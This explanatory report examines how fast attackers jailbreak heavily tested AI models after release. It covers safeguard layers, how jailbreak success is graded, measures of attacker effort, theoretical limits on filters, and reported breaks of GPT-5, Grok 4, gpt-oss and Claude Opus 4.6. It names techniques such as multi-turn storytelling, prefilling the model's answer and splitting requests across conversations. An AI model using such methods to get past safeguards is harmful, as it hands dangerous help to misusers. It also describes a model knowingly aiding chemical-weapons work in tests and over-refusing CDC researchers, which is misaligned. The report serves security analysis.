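# How quickly a determined attacker can break a heavily tested AI model after release

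## What counts as breaking a model, and how effort is measured

Testers inside and outside OpenAI spent about 5,000 hours attacking the language model GPT-5 before its release in August 2025, according to a company spokesperson cited in SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI's new safety-training method*. Within a day of the release, at least three groups of researchers claimed to have got past its safeguards.

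Large language models such as GPT-5 reply to text with text. Developers mostly run them on their own servers and let people reach them through a website or an API, a connection for other software. A model that can help a chemistry student can also help someone who wants to make a poison, so developers add safeguards. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests such models, defines safeguards in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* as technical measures that keep users from eliciting harmful information or actions. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Red teaming is the authorised search for jailbreaks and other weaknesses by staff, contractors or invited outsiders. The people on both sides of the GPT-5 story were therefore doing similar work, and whether their results conflict depends on what each side counted as a success and how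 it measured effort.

### The layers around a hosted model

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a full set of safeguards for a hypothetical developer. Real developers publish lists of safeguards with mostly the same parts.

Before a user types anything, the developer can check their identity, which makes it harder for a banned user to return under a new name. OpenAI lists "trust-based access" among the cybersecurity safeguards of its later model GPT-5.5. An input classifier, a separate and usually smaller automated system, then screens every request, rejects the harmful ones and logs the incident. Requests that pass reach the model, which the developer has trained to decline dangerous tasks. If the model answers anyway, an output classifier examines the question and answer together and can block the answer before it reaches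 the user. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of seven commercial models by the research organisation FAR.AI, recommends two more checks around this point, on the model's written reasoning and on its internal activity.

Other defenses act after the user has read the reply. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs more powerful classifiers offline to spot jailbreaks that the live ones missed. In Clymer and colleagues' scheme, repeated suspicious requests lead to a suspension, then a warning and a ban, and in egregious cases a human reviewer reports the user to the authorities. Their hypothetical developer also pays for reports of jailbreaks and retrains its model and classifiers every 24 hours on any jailbreaks found.

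A "broken" model can mean several different outcomes. An attacker may talk the model out of its training to refuse, only for an output classifier to block the reply. If the reply gets through and an offline check flags it later, the attacker keeps the reply but may lose the account. Losing the account matters much more to someone with two hundred questions than to someone with one. "Broken" means something different for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, because the developer's classifiers and bans no longer apply once the model runs on someone else's machine.

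### Grades of success

The clearest published grading is in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), though the company has a stake in it. The report concerns Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026 with unusually strict cybersecurity safeguards. It sorts cybersecurity requests into four classes: prohibited uses such as writing ransomware, high-risk dual use such as developing software exploits, low-risk dual use such as finding flaws that other tools already find, and benign use such as debugging. The model's classifiers should block everything prohibited or high-risk. They also deliberately block a large share of low-risk requests and some benign ones, to reduce the chance that a borderline harmful request gets through. Anthropic calls these blocked but probably harmless requests the safety margin.

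A minor jailbreak draws out a response from inside that margin. The system fails to block something its designers set it to block, but the attacker gains almost nothing. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one harmful behaviour and little else, while a universal jailbreak is a reusable method that unlocks a whole class of them. The scheme is sensible, but the developer sets the margin and so has a large say in which breaks count as minor. A wide margin also produces more minor breaks, because there are more harmless responses that the system can fail to block.

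Suppose a bakery runs an assistant that must never give away the recipes of its 40 house cakes. To be safe, the bakery has a filter block nearly all questions about baking. On the first morning, a customer finds an odd phrasing that gets the assistant to state the oven temperature for a plain sponge, and posts a screenshot claiming the assistant was "broken in an hour". The filter should have stopped the question, but the temperature is in every cookbook and no recipe has leaked. If the customer had obtained the full recipe for one house cake, the bakery would have to concede a narrow break, though a tester looking only for universal jailbreaks would still record none. If the phrasing had worked for 24 of the 40 cakes, whether it counted as a universal jailbreak would depend on the threshold the tester used.

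Those thresholds differ. Anthropic worries most about techniques that extract detailed and accurate information for the majority of questions in a domain, so 24 out of 40 would meet that threshold. It would fall short for Timm and colleagues, who require success on at least 75% of a domain's requests (they use five domains with 72 requests each). Clymer and colleagues are stricter still, defining a universal jailbreak as one that turns any question into a prompt that gets the same response as unrestricted access would.

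A technique's score also depends on how replies are graded. Timm and colleagues did not check whether answers were accurate, so their test is easier to pass than Anthropic's standard as worded. But their automated graders missed 23.6% of the replies that human reviewers counted as jailbreaks. If that miss rate were the same for every technique, one that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fall below the threshold.

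Two studies of Fable 5 produced very different results, which can both be correct because the studies used different methods. Timm and colleagues ran 1,500 combinations of known techniques against the model and found no universal jailbreak. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) put 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories to a set of models that included Fable 5, and counted 620 harmful completions from Fable 5, each confirmed by at least four of five AI judges. The second study counted single replies, covered a wider range of subjects and used adaptive attacks, which adjust to the defence as they go and which Timm and colleagues left out.

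The effort needed to jailbreak a model depends heavily on the subject of the request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's red teaming, Davies said his team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on the biological requests its developer had worked hardest to block, and about ten minutes on other harmful requests to the same model. Anthropic has also drafted a four-part severity scale, on which the same output can rate as serious one year and not at all serious later, once ordinary tools can do the same job.

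### Measures of effort

"Time to break" can refer to several quantities, and reports often leave open which one they mean.

| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | Hours or days from release to the first reported success | How many people tried, and how long they had practised on earlier models |
| One person's hours | A single tester's working time | The tester's skill, and the techniques that he or she already knew |
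| A crowd's combined hours | Everyone's working time added up | Duplicated work, and the spread of skill in the crowd |
| Dollars | Usually the price of the queries sent to the model | Wages, and the cost of building the attack tools |
| Computing time | The machine's work in an automated search | The human design of the search, and accounts lost to bans |

Headlines report calendar time, which is probably the least informative measure of effort. If a thousand curious people each try for three hours on the evening of a release, they put in 3,000 hours in total, but less than a day has passed. AISI expects more people to try as deployment continues, so a later day may include far more attempts than an early one.

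Working hours are a better measure, but the hours to a first success don't show how much longer further successes take. Clymer and colleagues instead propose a curve that relates hours spent to requests fulfilled. Each member of a red team works through a set of harmful requests, and the developer grades each reply from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards). One tester might get a first answer in ten minutes and need another sixty hours for the next twenty. Testers who kept losing accounts would spend their time opening new ones, so the main test replaces each ban with a notice that the tester would have lost the account and a time penalty added to their score. A separate team works out how large the penalty should be by trying to get round the identity checks.

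The purpose of measuring effort is to compare the time an attacker loses to the safeguards with the time the model would save. If breaking the model takes more time than its answers would save, the safeguards are effective even though someone can get past them.

Combined hours also apply only to the version of the system that was tested. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that withstood thousands of hours of human red teaming for universal jailbreaks, but refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of extra computing. For the updated version, which raised refusals by only 0.38%, the company reported similar robustness on synthetic evaluations. The prototype's thousands of hours can't be attributed to the updated version without a new test.

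Dollar figures look like the most exact measure of effort. Timm and colleagues estimate the cost of an attack by multiplying the price of one attempt, the number of candidate techniques an attacker tries before one works, and the number of attempts spent on each candidate. They assume the attacker saves money by first screening each candidate on 8 requests, then running a full trial of 103 only on those that succeed on at least half. They calculate that a sample of 103 is needed to distinguish a technique that works 75% of the time from one that works 85% of the time. They also correct for near-duplicates, so that ten variations on one idea don't count as ten separate discoveries.

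Suppose an attempt costs one cent, a tenth of candidates survive the screen, and one in a hundred proves universal. The average candidate then takes 8 attempts plus a tenth of the remaining 95, or 17.5, so testing a hundred candidates costs $17.50. Without the screen, the same hundred take 10,300 attempts and cost $103. The published estimate for chemical-weapons requests to Grok 4.5, a SpaceXAI model, is also much lower with the screen ($102) than without it ($719), although the safeguards are identical and only the attacker's method differs. Both estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, and Timm and colleagues offer them as relative comparisons.

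### What the attacker can see

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, sorts attacks by how much the attacker knows. Its definitions come from a chapter on predictive systems, such as spam filters, but people who test language models use the same terms. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its design and training data. A black-box attacker has only the interface that ordinary users have. With a hosted assistant, this attacker sees the replies and, at most, a notice that the system has blocked a request. A grey-box attacker knows more than a black-box attacker but less than a white-box one.

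Official testers often have grey-box access. OpenAI gave AISI's team non-public prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models without certain guardrails, its internal policy guidance on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the automated monitors that watch for such misuse. It also switched off some protections so that the team could test one part at a time. A tester who can read why a monitor flagged an attempt learns far more from the failure than an outsider who sees only that it failed. An hour of grey-box work may therefore be worth many hours of black-box work, though how many is hard to say. An attack that succeeds with some protections off shows a weakness in the layer being tested, but an outsider might not be able to repeat it on the finished product.

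### Why the hours do not divide

Comparing 5,000 hours of testing with the one day it took to break the model does not show that attackers are about 200 times as efficient as defenders. By the same calculation, a developer who tested for only one hour and whose model was broken an hour after release would appear to be as efficient as the attacker.

Red teamers spend their hours finding as many weaknesses as possible and checking the repairs, without blocking ordinary customers, while an attacker needs only one success, on a subject of the attacker's choosing. OpenAI had activated additional safeguards for biology and chemistry in GPT-5, but the claimed jailbreaks produced instructions for incendiary devices, so the attackers may never have tested the best-defended part of the system. The total hours counted for attackers are also incomplete, because people who try for a weekend and fail seldom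 publish their hours.

Attackers also reuse a great deal of earlier work. Davies's team once broke a model in about ten minutes with a public attack that they already knew, and that time doesn't include the work of inventing the attack. Likewise, Timm and colleagues put the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak in Grok 4.5 at about $58, but they assembled their attacks from 67 building blocks, most of them from published papers, code repositories and online forums. Developers do patch the exact prompts that circulate widely, so an attacker usually has to adapt a known idea, but that still takes much less work than coming up with a new one.

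Effort figures are more useful when the same attackers test different models. Davies's team took ten minutes to break one model and more than seven hours to break another released six months later, a difference that the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives as 40-fold. Davies calls time to attack "a pretty rough metric", and part of the gap may come from whether a ready-made attack was available. Timm and colleagues varied the assumptions behind their prices and found that the dollar amounts changed a good deal but the ranking of the models did not.

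## Theory: why one attacker can beat a large testing effort

Someone who spends 1,000 hours attacking a system can beat a defender who has tested it for ten million hours, even if the two are equally good at finding flaws. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, made this argument about ordinary software in 2001, mostly with arithmetic. Anderson recalls in *Security Economics* that some people credit the talk he gave that December with founding the field.

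### Anderson's calculation

In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson imagines an operating system with a million flaws, each of which would take a tester a billion hours on average to find. Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army, wants the list of informers on a British Army computer. He has a day job and can spare 1,000 hours a year for testing. Brian, who defends the computer, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and help from allied governments, which together give him ten million hours of testing a year. Paddy needs to find only one flaw that Brian has missed.

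With a million flaws that each take an average of a billion hours to find, testing uncovers about one flaw every thousand hours, so Paddy can expect to find one in his first year. Brian finds about 10,000, which is only 1% of the total, so the chance that he has already found and fixed Paddy's flaw is about 1%.

The chance of finding a particular flaw in H hours of testing is 1 − e^(−λH), where λ, the flaw's discovery rate, is one divided by the average number of hours it takes to find. The formula assumes that the chance of finding the flaw is the same small number λ in every hour. The chance of missing it for H hours in a row is then (1 − λ)^H, which is very close to e^(−λH). For Brian, λH is ten million divided by a billion, or 0.01, so his chance of finding the flaw is just under 1%.

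The 2001 paper prints 100,000 flaws and 10%, both ten times what its own inputs give. *System Evaluation and Assurance*, a chapter in the second edition of Anderson's textbook, has the correct figures. In that version, the defender can also draft 50,000 computer science graduates and test for 100 million hours a year. After ten years and a billion hours of testing, the formula gives him a 63% chance of having found the attacker's first flaw. By then the attacker has found about nine more, and the defender has about a 1% chance of knowing all ten.

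Fixing 10,000 flaws also barely slows the attacker. Paddy's chance of finding at least one flaw in 1,000 hours falls from 63.2% to 62.8%. To double the time Paddy needs, Brian would have to test for about 690 million hours.

### Easy flaws and hard flaws

Anderson's figures are invented, and the assumption that all flaws are equally hard to find is unrealistic. Testing achieves more when some flaws are easier to find than others. For example, a system might have 100 easy flaws that each take 10,000 hours on average to find, and a million hard ones that each take a billion hours. An attacker facing the untested system would find an easy flaw every 100 hours on average and a hard one every 1,000 hours, so finding the first flaw of either kind would take about 91 hours on average. The table shows what happens if the developer fixes every flaw as soon as a tester finds it.

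| Hours of testing | Easy flaws left | Hard flaws left | Attacker's average hours to a first break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 91 |
| 10,000 | 37 | 999,990 | 214 |
| 30,000 | 5 | 999,970 | 668 |
| 100,000 | almost certainly 0 | 999,900 | 1,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 0 | 990,050 | 1,010 |

The first 100,000 hours of testing make the attacker's job eleven times as long, but the next 9.9 million make it only 1% longer. A developer would see the testers' discoveries slow from one every 91 hours to one every 1,000 hours, and might conclude that the system had few flaws left when 99.99% of the hard flaws were still there.

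Real systems probably have flaws at many levels of difficulty. Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999) showed in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* that after t hours of testing, the overall failure rate of such a system is about k/t, where k is a constant that depends on the quality of the original system and the scope of the tests. By then, testers have found nearly all the flaws that take much less than t hours to find, and flaws that take much longer rarely cause failures, so most of the remaining failures come from flaws that take roughly t hours. If the density of flaws with discovery rate λ is k/λ, the total failure rate after t hours is the integral of λ × (k/λ) × exp(−λt) over all λ, which equals k/t.

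The average time to the next failure is then t/k, so doubling the testing doubles the time an attacker needs. This is far better for the defender than Anderson's example, but reliability still grows slowly. Brady and colleagues show that this is the fastest growth a large system can normally achieve, and it fits measurements of bugs in IBM's mainframe operating systems and other commercial software.

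The constant k also depends on where the testers look. A team that concentrates on one part of a system makes that part more reliable but learns almost nothing about the rest. In Brady and colleagues' experience, a new tester who takes over software that another team has finished testing often finds important bugs quite quickly. Something similar may have happened with GPT-5, whose claimed jailbreaks fell outside the subjects where OpenAI had added safeguards.

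There is good evidence that ordinary software has many hard flaws. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) examined a decade of public vulnerability records and found that disclosures more than doubled in 2026, as AI agents became better at finding flaws. Reports of severe bugs that had survived ten years or more in widely used code, despite a great deal of testing, became several times more frequent. This also suggests that λ depends on the searcher's tools as well as on the flaw, so a developer's earlier testing loses some of its value when attackers get better tools.

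It is harder to say whether language models have a similar reserve of weaknesses. A programmer can't fix a jailbreak by correcting a faulty line of code, and retraining a model can change its response to many prompts at once, for better or worse. Anderson's model identifies what the time to break GPT-5 would depend on, but it can't predict the time itself. The relevant quantities are how many separate weaknesses there are, how hard each is to find, and how many hours people spend looking.

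### Crowds

One person working eight hours a day needs 125 days to put in 1,000 hours. Five hundred people working two hours each can do it in a day. If a system takes 1,000 hours to break on average, both efforts have a 63% chance of breaking it at least once. But the crowd, if it succeeds, does so on the day of release, while the lone attacker may take four months.

Each member of the crowd has only about a 0.2% chance of succeeding, so someone who breaks a model in an evening need not be unusually skilled. A report that "a researcher broke the model in two hours" leaves out the other 499 people. It can also hide real progress by the developer, because the model is broken on the first day with or without testing. With the whole crowd working at once, the system in the table would have lasted about eleven minutes on average without any testing, and it lasts two hours after 100,000 hours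 of testing.

This arithmetic holds only if the 500 people try different attacks. If they all copy one prompt from the same forum, they are little more effective than one attacker. The arithmetic also leaves out differences in skill, and a larger crowd probably includes some better attackers.

Developers have one advantage over the crowd because they can see inside the system. *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, by Anderson, considers a product that paid staff test with access to the source code, and that tens of thousands of outsiders then test without it. Anderson argues that even if flaws are 100 times as hard to find from outside, the outsiders' total effort soon far outweighs the staff's. If each of the 5,000 hours spent testing GPT-5 had been worth 100 outside hours, 50,000 users could have matched the total by spending ten hours each. Anderson adds that evaluators paid by the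 vendor are often much worse at finding flaws than the people who attack a product after release, such as competitors and research students trying to build a reputation.

### Proofs that safeguards have limits

Anderson assumes that some flaws remain after testing. Several groups have tried to prove something similar for language models, either for the model's training or for the filters around it.

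Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved source of text and a badly behaved one. Safety training reduces the weight of the bad source but may not bring it to zero. A prompt also changes the weights, because the model continues a text in the manner of whichever source was more likely to have produced it. They prove that as long as the bad source's weight is above zero, some prompt will make the model behave almost exactly like that source, and that the probability of bad behaviour increases with the length of the prompt.

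The length required depends on β, which measures how clearly an average sentence from the bad source indicates its origin. Each such sentence typically multiplies the odds in favour of the bad source by at least exp(β). If β is 1, about 14 sentences bring a source with a weight of one in a million to even odds, and about 21 do the same for a weight of one in a billion. If training made the behaviour a thousand times rarer, the attacker would therefore need only seven more sentences.

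The proof requires the two sources to stay distinguishable however long the prompt becomes. Wolf and colleagues found some support for their assumptions in experiments on Meta's LLaMA models. The theorem covers only the model itself, so a separate classifier could still block the prompt or the reply. It also doesn't address whether the model's answers are correct, and a model that describes a dangerous procedure may still get it wrong.

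Filters have a different kind of limit. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue that no filter can recognise every malicious program, because Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can work out what every possible program will do from its text. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, so they add an argument that works for replies of limited length. If a model can disguise its answer in a way that only the user knows how to reverse, any innocent-looking reply might be harmful. A filter that judges replies by what they mean to the user would then have to allow all of them or none.

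That argument holds only if the model can carry out the disguise without mistakes, which the models of 2023 often could not do unaided. Glukhov and colleagues also point out that a user who knows how harmless pieces fit together can ask for them in separate conversations and combine them afterwards. They conclude that developers should treat misuse as a security problem and rely more on access controls and user monitoring.

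*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) gives a more general rule. If a model can produce any finite string of text, a perfect filter exists exactly when some algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy. Where no such algorithm exists, any filter that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted outputs. Those outputs can still be a tiny fraction of what people ask for, and Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem sets no minimum average error rate. They also show that perfect enforcement is possible when outputs have a maximum length and the policy is a fixed list of forbidden strings. Glukhov and colleagues reach a different result for short outputs because their policy depends on what the reader can decode.

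Even where a perfect filter exists, it may be too slow to use. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, consider a prompt filter that runs much faster than the model it protects, as most developers would want. Using a cryptographic puzzle that takes a fixed amount of computing to solve, they construct a model that can read harmful requests that a faster filter cannot distinguish from innocent ones. The proof assumes that such puzzles exist, as cryptographers generally believe. It shows only that some models defeat every fast filter, and Ball and colleagues accept that their model may be contrived. It also covers only filters without full access to the model's internals, so it doesn't rule out the checks on internal activity that FAR.AI recommends.

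The narrowest of these results concerns defences that rewrite prompts before the model sees them. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a defence can't do three things at once: leave every safe prompt unchanged, treat similar prompts similarly, and make every output safe. If each prompt has a danger score and anything below 5 is safe, the defence must leave prompts at 4.9, 4.99 and 4.999 unchanged. If it also treats similar prompts similarly, it must leave some prompt at exactly 5 unchanged, and that prompt isn't safe. Proving that clearly dangerous prompts also get through requires further assumptions about how steeply the score rises. The theorem doesn't cover classifiers that reject prompts, output filters, safety training or human review, which make up most of the safeguards on a hosted model.

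Apart from Wolf and colleagues' result on prompt length, none of these proofs shows much about how hard a jailbreak is to find. The others would still hold for a model whose only jailbreak took a billion hours to discover. They give good reason to distrust a promise of perfect safety, but they can't explain why someone was able to break a model within a day.

### Fixes, bans and useless flaws

Anderson's result depends heavily on each flaw needing its own fix. If finding one flaw let the defender close a whole class of them, the number of classes would matter far more than the number of flaws. If his million flaws fell into 100 such classes, testers would find each class after 100,000 hours on average. A million hours of testing would leave any given class open with a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and Paddy would almost certainly find nothing. With 10,000 classes, even Brian's ten million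 hours would leave 37% of them open, and Paddy's average time to find an open flaw would rise only from 1,000 hours to about 2,700.

Anderson himself recognized that one fix can remove many flaws. He gives the example of the stack overflow, a common programming error that lets an attacker write data where it doesn't belong. If 90% of a system's flaws are stack overflows and a new compiler traps them, he writes in *System Evaluation and Assurance*, they count as a single flaw in the model. But he adds that the industry took many years to fix stack overflows, and then only partly, while new kinds of flaw kept appearing. Timm and colleagues apply the same counting principle to jailbreaks when they correct for near-duplicates.

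Related flaws can also help attackers. Banks had protected cash-machine PINs with specialised processors for about 20 years when researchers published the first attacks in late 2000. Many more soon followed and, according to Anderson, left the technology largely ineffective. A published jailbreak could likewise show other attackers where to look, or it could lead the developer to fix a whole class of weaknesses.

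Developers could also try to make the critical part of the system small enough to test completely. That is difficult with a language model, since almost any part of it can contribute to a harmful answer. Glukhov and colleagues discuss restricting a model to replies that the developer has approved in advance, but this would make it much less useful.

The calculations so far also include no penalty for failed attempts, but developers of hosted models can ban people who keep trying. If an attacker loses an account after every ten hours of attempts and needs another ten to get a new one, a lone attacker who needs 1,000 hours would go through about 100 accounts and take twice as long. Bans would barely slow the crowd of 500, because each member tries for only two hours and most would finish before losing an account. Bans therefore work much better against a persistent individual than against a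 large number of curious people.

Research on other kinds of computer security suggests that detection can help defenders a good deal. *Whetstones* (2026), a study of malware, lists several advantages for defenders, including that one new rule protects millions of machines and that defenders have 10,000 to 100,000 times as much data to learn from as an attacker gathers by probing. It also notes that getting round a single rule takes an attacker almost no effort. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), AI agents attacked one another's computer systems while trying to keep their own running, and attack and defence were nearly equally successful. Those contests involved software flaws and live opponents, so they are only indirect evidence about jailbreaks.

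If attacks cost little, a defender may do better to spend money on responding to breaks than on finding more flaws. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) analyses a game in which the defender invests first and the attacker responds. When attacks cost very little in this model, the defender does best by putting all its extra money into faster response. Compared with a defender who can invest only in discovery, this cuts the expected time that the system stays compromised from 0.79 to 0.30 units and the defender's total cost from 6.57 to 4.10. Faster repair also gives the attacker less reason to try. These figures depend on the game's settings and don't measure how quickly real developers close jailbreaks.

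Finally, a flaw may be useless to the person who finds it. Anderson allows that perhaps only 1% of the bugs in his example affect security. That would raise the attacker's average time to find a useful one from 1,000 hours to 100,000, and the crowd of 500 would need 100 days instead of one. Language models are similar, since minor and narrow jailbreaks are much less useful than universal ones. A first break on the day of release is therefore weak evidence of when someone will find a universal jailbreak.

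A jailbreak might also make the model's answers worse, leaving the attacker with poor advice. This protection seems to be disappearing as models improve. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models and found that the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance, while the more capable Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7%. The most advanced jailbreaks caused almost no loss.

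## Reports from outside attackers on released models

Nearly all public claims of a fast break describe a first success, often on a single request. Many come from companies that sell protection for AI models, and few include the number of failed attempts. The claims about GPT-5 are the easiest to assess because several groups attacked the model in the same week and OpenAI gave figures for its own testing.

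### GPT-5

OpenAI has given two different figures for that testing. A spokesperson told SC Media that it included about 5,000 hours of red teaming. But CyberScoop's *Guess what else GPT-5 is bad at?* (2025) quotes the system card, OpenAI's safety report on the model, which gives more than 9,000 hours from over 400 external testers and experts. The spokesperson may have counted only some of the campaigns. The larger figure averages about 22 hours per person. The testers' priorities included the planning of violent attacks, which is close to the area where outsiders later succeeded.

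*GPT-5 Jailbreak with Echo Chamber and Storytelling* (Jordà, 2025), published a day after GPT-5's release on 7 August 2025, describes how the security company NeuralTrust got instructions for a Molotov cocktail from the model's chat version in a three-message conversation. NeuralTrust had only black-box access, according to Techzine's *GPT-5 jailbroken within 24 hours*. The company tried only one harmful subject and recorded one success, and Jordà doesn't say how many attempts that took.

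Another security company, Tenable, used a similar method to get the same recipe from GPT-5 in four questions, within 24 hours of the release. Neither company checked the other's work, but two matching results make it hard to doubt that GPT-5 would give out the recipe. The recipe is of little use to an attacker, since it has been public for generations. SecurityWeek's *Red Teams Jailbreak GPT-5 With Ease, Warn It’s ‘Nearly Unusable’ for Enterprise* describes it as a common way to prove a jailbreak.

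The "nearly unusable" in that headline comes from a third company, whose results are harder to interpret. SPLX's *GPT-5 Under Fire* (2025) reports running more than 1,000 attack scenarios against the model with no system prompt (the standing instructions a business gives a model before users reach it), with a basic one, and with one that SPLX had strengthened using its own product. GPT-5 scored 11 out of 100 overall without a system prompt, 57 with the basic one and 55 with SPLX's. SPLX nevertheless concludes that its product brings GPT-5 up to the standard large companies need.

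The test's design explains part of the very low first score. One of its measures, "business alignment", covers whether a model refuses tasks outside its assigned job, and a model with no system prompt has no assigned job. GPT-5 scored 1.74 on this measure and the older GPT-4o scored zero. GPT-4o's security score also fell from 82 to 52 when SPLX added the basic safety instructions, which raises doubt about whether that score measures how secure the model is.

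SPLX scored GPT-4o as much safer than GPT-5 overall, while Microsoft's red team had rated GPT-5's safety profile among the strongest of any OpenAI model. SPLX's co-founder, Ante Gojsalic, told CyberScoop that OpenAI and Microsoft had probably run a narrow set of tests with little relevance to industry. OpenAI could make a similar objection to SPLX's tests, because many of them concern leaked data or off-topic replies, not dangerous knowledge.

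In the replies that SC Media and CyberScoop printed, OpenAI's spokesperson did not dispute the jailbreaks. The company said it was continually improving its safeguards and pointed to StrongReject, an academic test of jailbreak resistance on which GPT-5 had performed about as well as GPT-4o. Tenable also reported that OpenAI said it was implementing fixes.

### Grok 4

NeuralTrust had made a similar claim a month earlier about Grok 4, which xAI (now SpaceXAI) launched on 9 July 2025. Pignati (2025) dates the first success to 11 July in *Grok-4 Jailbreak*. His account is more informative than the one for GPT-5 because it includes failures. The testers got step-by-step instructions in 67% of attempts for a Molotov cocktail, 50% for methamphetamine and 30% for a toxin. Pignati doesn't give the number of attempts, so these percentages could come from as few as three, two and ten attempts respectively.

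If the pattern is real, the Molotov recipe was the easiest of the three to get. It was also the only subject that NeuralTrust reported testing on GPT-5, so the GPT-5 result shows little about how that model would have handled the other two.

A 30% success rate gives little protection when an attacker can retry without penalty. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, five attempts will produce at least one success 83% of the time. An attacker who needs twenty successful answers would need about 67 attempts on average, which gives the developer many more chances to notice and ban the account.

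The two-day figure also excludes earlier work. NeuralTrust combined a technique it had published in June 2025 with one Microsoft researchers had published in April 2024. It tested Grok 4 through the API without a system prompt, so the result may not apply to products whose operators add their own instructions. Pignati reports no reply from xAI.

NeuralTrust's description of the attack also seems to have become more confident over time. SecurityWeek quoted NeuralTrust as writing that the last stage "typically succeeds within two iterations" and that the model otherwise refuses. According to Pignati's article, which NeuralTrust updated in October 2026, the last stage succeeded within two turns in every case where the first stage had worked.

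### Pliny the Liberator

Pliny the Liberator is the pseudonym of an attacker who announces jailbreaks on the social network X, often on the day a model comes out. According to *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (Gülen, 2025), by August 2025 he had broken nearly every major OpenAI release of the previous year and a half within hours or days. His record is better evidence of a regular pattern than any single company's claim, because he attacked one developer's models repeatedly. The security companies mostly withhold their prompts, but he publishes many of his on the code-sharing site GitHub, where other people can try them. More than 10,000 users have starred the collection.

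Gülen's main example is gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025. Pliny posted screenshots in which the models appeared to give instructions for methamphetamine, Molotov cocktails, the nerve agent VX and malware, and remarked that it "took some tweakin". His approach resembled one he had used on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so he had earlier work to build on. Gülen says Pliny succeeded within hours of the release, but dates the release to 7 August, a day after the date on Pliny's post. At least one of these dates must be wrong, so unchecked times like these should be treated with caution.

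Because the models are open-weight, Pliny had to overcome only their training to refuse. OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss also relied on "worst-case fine-tuning", in which a developer deliberately trains its own model to be as dangerous as possible. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even then the models stayed below the company's high-risk thresholds. If they were right, the jailbreak on the first day made the models easier to misuse but did not undermine the case for releasing them.

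Around the same time, OpenAI opened a $500,000 contest for finding new risks in gpt-oss. Gülen thinks Pliny probably hurt his chances of a prize by publishing his result instead of submitting it.

### The claim of 30 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6

The fastest claimed break of a heavily protected model comes from a press release, AIM Intelligence's *Leading AI Model Claude Opus 4.6 Bypassed in 30 Minutes* (2026). AIM Intelligence, a safety company in Seoul, says it got past the model's safeguards within 30 minutes of its release on 6 February 2026 and obtained detailed instructions about sarin, anthrax and smallpox. It also says it had recently broken Google's Gemini 3 Pro in under five minutes. As a demonstration, it had Gemini write a satirical presentation about its own failure.

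Anthropic's classifiers guard Opus 4.6 against requests about biological weapons. If AIM Intelligence obtained usable help with anthrax or smallpox, it defeated both the model's training and those classifiers, which would be far more serious than getting a Molotov recipe. But language models can write convincing procedures that don't work, and no outside biologist appears to have checked the ones AIM Intelligence received. Nobody independent seems to have confirmed the reported time of 30 minutes either. The sarin result is weaker evidence that the classifiers failed than the anthrax and smallpox results, because sarin is a chemical weapon and Anthropic had left chemical weapons out of its strictest protections when it introduced them in 2025.

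Anthropic itself reported weaknesses in its models that same week. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) quotes the company as writing that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 showed "elevated susceptibility to harmful misuse" in some settings where the model operates a computer. In some of these tests, the model knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons. This makes it more believable that someone could get harmful replies from Opus 4.6, but it isn't evidence about how long an outsider would need.

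### Later models

FAR.AI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro for its report *Security Stress Test* (May 2026). Its testers succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests in every domain, using methods that needed little skill. A jailbreak already published for the previous DeepSeek model worked unchanged. Anyone with that jailbreak could break the new model immediately, and the developer could have found the problem before release by trying the old prompt once.

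The most recent claim concerns Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when asked directly. Compliance rose to as much as 99.4% when the researchers started the model's answer for it, and the same short piece of text worked in every domain they tested. This is a universal jailbreak by almost any threshold. A developer that tested only direct requests would have thought the model very safe.

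*No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, an article in The Next Web, reports that researchers at the technology company Cisco claimed in 2026 to have obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They did so within five conversational turns, with success rates of up to 88%. Five turns may take only a few minutes to type, but working out what to type can take much longer. The article also reports a drawback of stricter blocking, which is that Claude refused to help researchers from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak.

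These are the main public reports in order of date, except for the disputed claims about Claude Fable 5, which have a much fuller record.

| Model and release | Time to the claimed break | Who claimed it | What they obtained | Layers defeated | Independent confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
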